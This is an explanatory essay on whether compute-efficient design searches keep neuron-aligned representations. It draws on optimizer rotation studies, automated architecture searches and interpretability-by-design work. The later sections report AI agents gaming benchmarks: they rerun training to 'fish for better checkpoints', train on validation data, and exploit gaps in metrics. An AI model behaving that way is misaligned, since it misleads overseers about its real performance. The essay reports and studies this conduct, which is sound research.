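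The new intermediate layer has no nonlinearity, so its axes are arbitrary, like those of the linear network in the first section. Factorization therefore keeps the neurons' privileged basis but adds a space without one. All 16,384 neurons now depend on the same 1,024 directions. If the model still passes the same number of features through this layer, they have to overlap more, which increases interference.

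Factorization and pruning might also preserve different features. Factorization usually keeps the directions with the largest singular values. In the associative-memory model of Wang and colleagues, SGD would tend to store common facts more strongly than rare ones. Discarding the weaker directions would then lose rare facts first, whereas pruning seems to spare rare features. Muon's more even singular values could reduce this bias, but would also leave fewer directions that can be discarded with little loss. Repeating the SAE comparisons on factorized models would test both predictions.

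### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can do this without matching the teacher's neurons, and separately trained networks often learn different neurons. A student that starts from some of the teacher's layers may inherit their neurons, but further training can change what those neurons represent. Either way, the student's nonlinearities give it a privileged basis.

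In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2. The main task was to continue a sequence of numbers embedded among other words. They disabled attention heads and MLPs one at a time and kept those whose removal reduced the preference for the correct answer by at least 20%. The resulting circuits retained about 80% of that preference in both models.

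The student relied more heavily on fewer components. Some of its heads and MLPs combined functions that were spread across several components in the teacher, and it had no counterpart to a teacher head that attended to earlier members of the sequence. Haskins and Adams saw similar changes in a BERT model and its student, and in a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit found in a teacher therefore does not reliably describe its student, even when both give the same answers.

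The study treated each MLP as a single component, so it can't show whether individual neurons became more polysemantic. GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons and DistilGPT2 has 18,432. If DistilGPT2 represents more than half as many features in its MLPs as GPT-2 does, each of its neurons must represent more features on average. Training SAEs on the neurons of both models and measuring how widely the features are spread would show whether that happens.

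## What a search for low loss per unit of compute selects

A search that ranks designs only by loss per unit of compute will keep basis alignment if the alignment, or something that comes with it, lowers the loss or the compute required. The evidence on whether this happens in the residual stream seems to conflict. Elhage and colleagues rotated the stream during training without hurting performance, but other researchers rotated Adam's axes and slowed training.

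### Which rotations slow Adam down

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, left the network unchanged and ran Adam in randomly rotated axes, much as OrthoAdam does. A rotation that mixed all the parameters slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%. The same rotation made no difference to SGD, as the theory predicts.

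This rotation was much broader than the one in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, which mixed only residual channels. In a global rotation, part of a word's embedding can share an axis with part of a neuron's weights ten layers later. Maes and colleagues also tried narrower rotations and found that the narrower the rotation, the less harm it did.

| Weights that the rotation mixes | Effect on Adam in transformers |
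|---|---|
| All weights in the model | Largest slowdown |
| All weights in one matrix | Smaller slowdown |
| Weights that leave the same input coordinate | Smaller still |
| Weights that enter the same output coordinate | No significant harm, and a slight gain in GPT-2 |

In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, each neuron has one weight per channel, so rotating the stream mixes weights that enter the same neuron. This is the harmless case in the last row. In a matrix that writes to the stream, the rotation mixes weights that leave the same neuron. Maes and colleagues saw some harm from this second kind of mixing, but they applied it to every matrix, including those that read from the stream. There it mixes the weights of different neurons, which rotating the stream never does.

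A small example shows why mixing neurons would be worse than mixing channels. Suppose two neurons each read from two channels, and the first neuron's gradients are 100 times larger. With one row per neuron, the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\0.03&0.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows Adam's first step (ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign) if we rotate the gradient by the usual 53 degrees beforehand and undo the rotation afterwards.

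| Rotation | Step for the first neuron | Step for the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Mixes the channels | (0.2, 1.4) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Mixes the neurons | (1.4, 1.4) | (−0.2, −0.2) |

A rotation that mixes the channels changes the direction of the steps, but both neurons still move equally far. If the rotation mixes the neurons, the first neuron's gradient dominates the second's, and the second neuron moves slowly and in the wrong direction. So Adam seems to benefit from having a separate step size for each neuron, but not for each channel.

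The embedding matrix fits this explanation. When Maes and colleagues mixed all the weights within one matrix of GPT-2, the model was most sensitive to changes in the embedding matrix, and they suspect this is because some tokens are much more common than others. Mixing only the weights that belong to one token, as a rotation of the residual stream does, had no noticeable effect. The attention layers' value matrices fit less well. They read from the stream, but mixing only the weights that enter the same output coordinate hurt performance about as much as mixing the whole matrix. That harm must have been small, because it didn't show up when the same kind of rotation covered every matrix.

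Maes and colleagues found that Adam, too, trains GPT-2 considerably better in axes other than the standard ones. Every few hundred steps, they computed the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient, $G=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and ran Adam in the axes given by $U$ and $V$. In these axes, the gradient is the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$. Adam's first step turns its diagonal entries into 1, and rotating the result back gives $UV^{\top}$, which is Muon's update. An efficiency search that starts from Adam could therefore improve by moving towards optimizers like SOAP and Muon, which don't give the layers a shared set of axes.

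### Small rotations of the data

In some problems the standard axes matter a great deal. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane. One class formed two clusters, one above the other. The other class formed a single cluster to their left, halfway between them in height, so the ideal boundary has a bend. Adam learned a bent boundary, while plain gradient descent learned a straight one. After they rotated the data by only 5.6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than the one from gradient descent.

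An example with invented numbers shows how such a small rotation can matter. Suppose a neuron that responds more to the upper cluster has a gradient of (10, 0.5), and one that responds more to the lower cluster has (10, −0.5). Adam's first step turns these into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the neurons move in different directions and together can form a bend. Rotating the data by 5.6 degrees changes the gradients to about (9.9, 1.5) and (10.0, 0.5). Adam's first step is then (1, 1) for both neurons, so they move in the same direction.

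DePavia and colleagues prove a version of this for an optimizer that uses only the sign of the current gradient, if the signal along the first axis is strong enough. Their experiments with Adam gave the same result. Adam recovered the bent boundary when they ran it in axes computed from the gradients, but they also had to raise $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 3.

Rotating the data mixes the weights that enter one neuron. This mixing did no harm in GPT-2, and the results probably differ because the toy data had a meaningful axis. A transformer's residual channels start out as random mixtures, so they have no meaningful axes for another random rotation to disrupt. The meaningful axes in a language model's input are the tokens, which Adam did depend on in GPT-2's embedding.

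### What the hardware favours

Computers also handle some axes more efficiently than others. In an MLP with 4,096 channels and 16,384 neurons, the two matrices need about 134 million multiplications per token. A ReLU needs 16,384 comparisons, while a nonlinearity based on the hidden vector's length needs 16,384 multiplications and a sum to compute that length. Both are negligible next to the matrix multiplications, so the number of arithmetic operations is no reason to prefer the ReLU.

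Communication between chips gives a weak reason to prefer ReLU to an isotropic nonlinearity, which rescales the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length. Suppose eight chips hold 2,048 neurons each. Each chip can apply ReLU to its own neurons without contacting the others, but to find the vector's length, the chips have to add up their partial sums. That sum is only one number per token, and RMSNorm already needs a similar one over the residual stream. The chips can even postpone the sum, because rescaling after the next matrix gives the same result. But this also means that, leaving biases aside, an isotropic layer multiplies every input by the same product of two matrices and then rescales the result, whereas a ReLU layer can switch each of its 16,384 neurons on or off separately.

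The network can skip work only for neurons whose activations are zero. If two neurons' activations are (5, 0), multiplying by the next matrix uses only the first neuron's weights. After the 53-degree rotation, the activations are (3, 4), and the multiplication uses both neurons' weights. If 10% of the 16,384 neurons are active, skipping the others cuts the second matrix's multiplications from 67 million to 6.7 million.

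The saving is hard to achieve in practice because GPUs process many tokens together, and different tokens activate different neurons. If 32 tokens each activate a random 10% of the neurons, about 97% of the neurons are active for at least one token, so the GPU has to load almost all the weights. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this by sending each token to a few large blocks of neurons. That makes the division into blocks matter, much as the division into heads matters in attention, but it adds no new reason for features to align with single neurons inside a block.

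Outlier channels increase rounding error in low-bit formats, as the quantization section explained, but sparsity doesn't if the other values are exactly zero. The 4-bit scheme from that section stores (8, 0, 0, 0) exactly and loses information only when the values beside the large one are small but not zero.

| Pressure | Neuron axes | Residual-stream axes |
|---|---|---|
| Different functions for different inputs | Strongly favours them | No effect |
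| Communication between chips | Weakly favours them | No effect |
| Adam's separate step sizes | Favours keeping neurons apart | No benefit to the loss |
| Skipping zeros | Favours them in small batches | No effect, since the stream has few zeros |
| Low-bit formats | Little effect if most neurons are at zero | Penalizes outlier channels |

If these arguments are right, a search should keep elementwise nonlinearities and be indifferent or hostile to outlier channels.

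### What searches have found so far

Ramachandran and colleagues found Swish, the function inside Llama's gated units, through an automated search published in 2018. They searched only among functions of a single number, so any function they found, including Swish, would act on each neuron separately.

*Primer* (2021), by David So and colleagues at Google, addresses the question more directly. They used evolutionary search to modify the program of a whole transformer, and scored each candidate by the loss it reached with a fixed amount of training compute. The candidates could combine coordinates, since the starting transformer already does so in its normalization. Most of the improvement came from two changes. The first was to square the output of the ReLU, which keeps the neuron axes privileged.

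The second change added a short convolution after the query, key and value matrices. It combines each coordinate with its own values at the two previous tokens. Because the weights differ between coordinates, rotating the coordinates within a head now changes the output. In this case, a search for efficiency added special axes where the standard transformer has none.

Lion, a 2023 optimizer, also came from an automated search over programs. It takes the sign of each coordinate of its averaged gradient, so it depends on the axes at least as much as Adam does. The search began from AdamW, which already treats every weight separately.

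Muon is a human-designed optimizer with no preferred axes. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, a LessWrong post, it came from original research in October 2024 for the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. It cut the training time by 21%. On fixed hardware, the contest's score is very close to loss per unit of compute, so this is the clearest case in which that standard has favoured a design without preferred axes. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 of the highest-scoring language models, and every optimizer that their developers have disclosed is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

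More recent searches use language models to propose candidates. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes four language-model agents that suggest, write, test and review optimizers. They build each optimizer from a fixed set of parts, including Adam's rescaling, Lion's signs and Muon's orthogonal update. The best result, RS-MR, adds two steps to Muon. It gives every row of the momentum matrix the same length before making the matrix orthogonal, then shrinks the update in blocks of weights where the momentum and the current gradient disagree.

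Both additions make the update depend on the axes again. Muon and RS-MR both turn the gradient from the Muon section, with 3 and 1 on its diagonal, into the identity (ignoring the blocks and the overall scale). If we rotate the gradient's output side by 53 degrees, Muon's update also rotates by 53 degrees, but RS-MR's rotates by only 50 because the row lengths depend on the axes. In matrices that write to the residual stream, each row corresponds to one of the stream's channels.

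Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 3.15 billion tokens of text. It reached a loss of 0.798 bits per byte, compared with 0.803 for Muon, 0.898 for AdamW and 0.920 for Lion. Loss fell about 20 times as much from AdamW to Muon as from Muon to RS-MR, so most of the gain came from the part that has no preferred axes. RS-MR's 0.57% gain over Muon could depend on tuning, and it is weak evidence about larger models.

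*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system with much more freedom. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, could propose any Python function that turns a tensor into another of the same size, within a limit on arithmetic operations. The search started from ReLU and soon rediscovered Swish and GELU. Later it found functions that also use the statistics of the whole batch. These scored very well on the small synthetic problems that guided the search, but much worse on image benchmarks, and some ran out of memory.

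The functions that transferred best act on each neuron separately. One of them multiplies GELU by a slowly fading wave:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)\left(1+\frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right).$$

The search scored functions by their error on inputs outside the training range, so it is only indirect evidence of what a search for low loss per unit of compute would select. Language models also base their proposals on published work, where nearly all activation functions are elementwise.

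| Component | Who or what found it | Axes it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | Automated search | Neurons |
| Squared ReLU | Automated search | Neurons |
| Primer's convolution | Automated search | Coordinates within attention heads |
| Lion | Automated search | Every weight |
| Muon | People | None |
| RS-MR | Language-model agents | Rows and blocks of each matrix |
| GELU with a wave | Language-model-driven search | Neurons |

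None of the automated searches in the table removed a set of special axes, and some added new ones. This is only weak evidence for the argument for neurons, because every search started from a design with elementwise functions or from an optimizer that people had already invented. A fairer test would compare isotropic and elementwise layers at equal compute, with width and optimizer tuned separately for each.

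### Can AI systems invent new training methods?

If AI systems mostly adjust existing designs, they will keep the axes that those designs have. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of whether AI systems can do more than that. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new method for the last stage of training. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

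Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score among the models by partly rebuilding that method, but scored below the original, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much stronger performance on a narrower skill, choosing experiments and interpreting the results while a fixed coding agent ran them. On open-ended AI research tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months.

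The two findings are compatible because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked scores, while Owen and Bye asked for a new idea. Efficiency contests also give quick feedback, and agents have made progress in them mainly with familiar techniques. When Prime Intellect ran agents on the nanoGPT speedrun without internet access, Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. In a similar contest for image classifiers, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, while Fable went further.

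Even this sort of tuning could change the residual stream by accident. He and colleagues found that outlier channels shrank when the learning rate fell or $\epsilon$ rose, and a search may adjust both. Changing the schedule cannot remove an elementwise nonlinearity, however. These systems are improving so fast that their record up to October 2026 is a poor guide to what they will invent in a few years.

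### What it costs to add alignment on purpose

Researchers have also tried to make neurons more readable by design. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) replaced the MLP's usual nonlinearity with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where the product is taken coordinate by coordinate. The softmax gives most of its weight to the largest coordinate, so SoLU favours features that have a neuron to themselves. It turns (5, 0) into about (4.97, 0), which is nearly unchanged. After the 53-degree rotation, (3, 4) becomes about (0.81, 2.92), and the length falls from 5 to 3.

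SoLU raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from about 35% to about 60% in most of the models that Anthropic tested, with almost no loss of performance. But the models performed well only with an extra LayerNorm after SoLU, and that step can amplify small activations. For example, SoLU turns (0.1, −0.1) into (0.055, −0.045), and LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and rescales the result to (1, −1). A model can therefore spread some features thinly over many neurons and recover them afterwards. Anthropic warned that SoLU may make some features easier to read by making others harder to find.

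Anthropic later tried to force the activations to be sparse, even allowing only one active neuron at a time. That rules out superposition, but Bricken and colleagues report that the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explain this with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features never occur together and each predict a different next token.

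- **The neuron responds only to A.** The model predicts perfectly when A is present. In the other three quarters of cases it has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82.
- **The neuron responds to A and B.** The model always has to guess between two tokens, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

The neuron that mixes two features is more useful, although it is less readable. The reason is more general than the example. If $F$ is the feature that is present and $N$ is the state of the neuron, the best possible loss is

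$$H(F\mid N)=H(F)-H(N),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The loss is lowest when $H(N)$ is highest, which happens when the neuron is on half the time. A neuron for one rare feature is almost always off and tells the next layer very little, so training favours adding more features to it. If A were present 70% of the time and the others 10% each, a neuron for A alone would do better, with a loss of 0.33 compared with 0.44 for A and B together. Most features in language are rare, however, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make language models fully monosemantic. The activations in their experiments were perfectly aligned with the axes, so even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee readable neurons.

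Sparse weights appear to work better but require far more compute. OpenAI's 2025 weight-sparse transformers, described earlier, needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss, but took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to reach similar ability. Part of this gap is due to hardware, because a GPU can't easily skip zeros scattered through a matrix. A search for low loss per unit of compute would not select such a model, however readable it is.

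### Adding readability to the score

A search could reward readability directly. If $L$ is the loss at a fixed amount of compute and $r$ is the share of readable neurons, it could minimize

$$L-\lambda r.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much extra loss the search would accept for more readable neurons. With $\lambda=0.1$, it would accept 0.01 more loss for every 10 percentage points. SoLU would easily be selected because it gains 25 points with almost no increase in loss, and the score would not measure the features it hides.

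Other measures are even easier to score well on without helping anyone understand the network. A single channel with a huge constant value is enough to produce high kurtosis, and even untrained models can get high automated interpretability scores.

A design could also raise its share of readable neurons by adding decoys, which are easy to read but barely affect the output. If 3,500 of a layer's 10,000 neurons are readable, adding 1,000 decoys that each detect one common word raises the share from 35% to 41%. Weighting each neuron by its effect on the model's predictions would prevent this. Comparing the score with its value after a random rotation would remove the credit for features that any set of axes would reveal, but it wouldn't detect decoys, because they are aligned with the axes.

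Searches exploit gaps like these without anyone intending it. AlphaEvolve's batch statistics improved the score that Vitvitskyi and colleagues had chosen but made the functions worse at other tasks. In Owen and Bye's test, both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Jaffe and Sherburn used an automated auditor to check every submission for cheating and confirmed its findings by hand. The most common violation was training on the validation data, though the auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the best current models.

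A measure that is harder to game would replace every neuron's activations with those predicted from its written explanation, then check how much the model's loss rises. Decoys wouldn't reduce that rise, and hidden features would increase it. A design could still move computation into its attention layers, so the test would have to cover those too. It would also be slow, because testing all 36,864 of GPT-2's MLP neurons on 1,000 tokens would need about 37 million predictions for each candidate.

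A faster option is to use readability only as a tie-breaker. Many candidates in a search differ in performance by less than the variation between random seeds, so choosing the most readable of these does not sacrifice performance. Researchers could then apply the slow test only to the few finalists, using neurons and text that were not used in the search.
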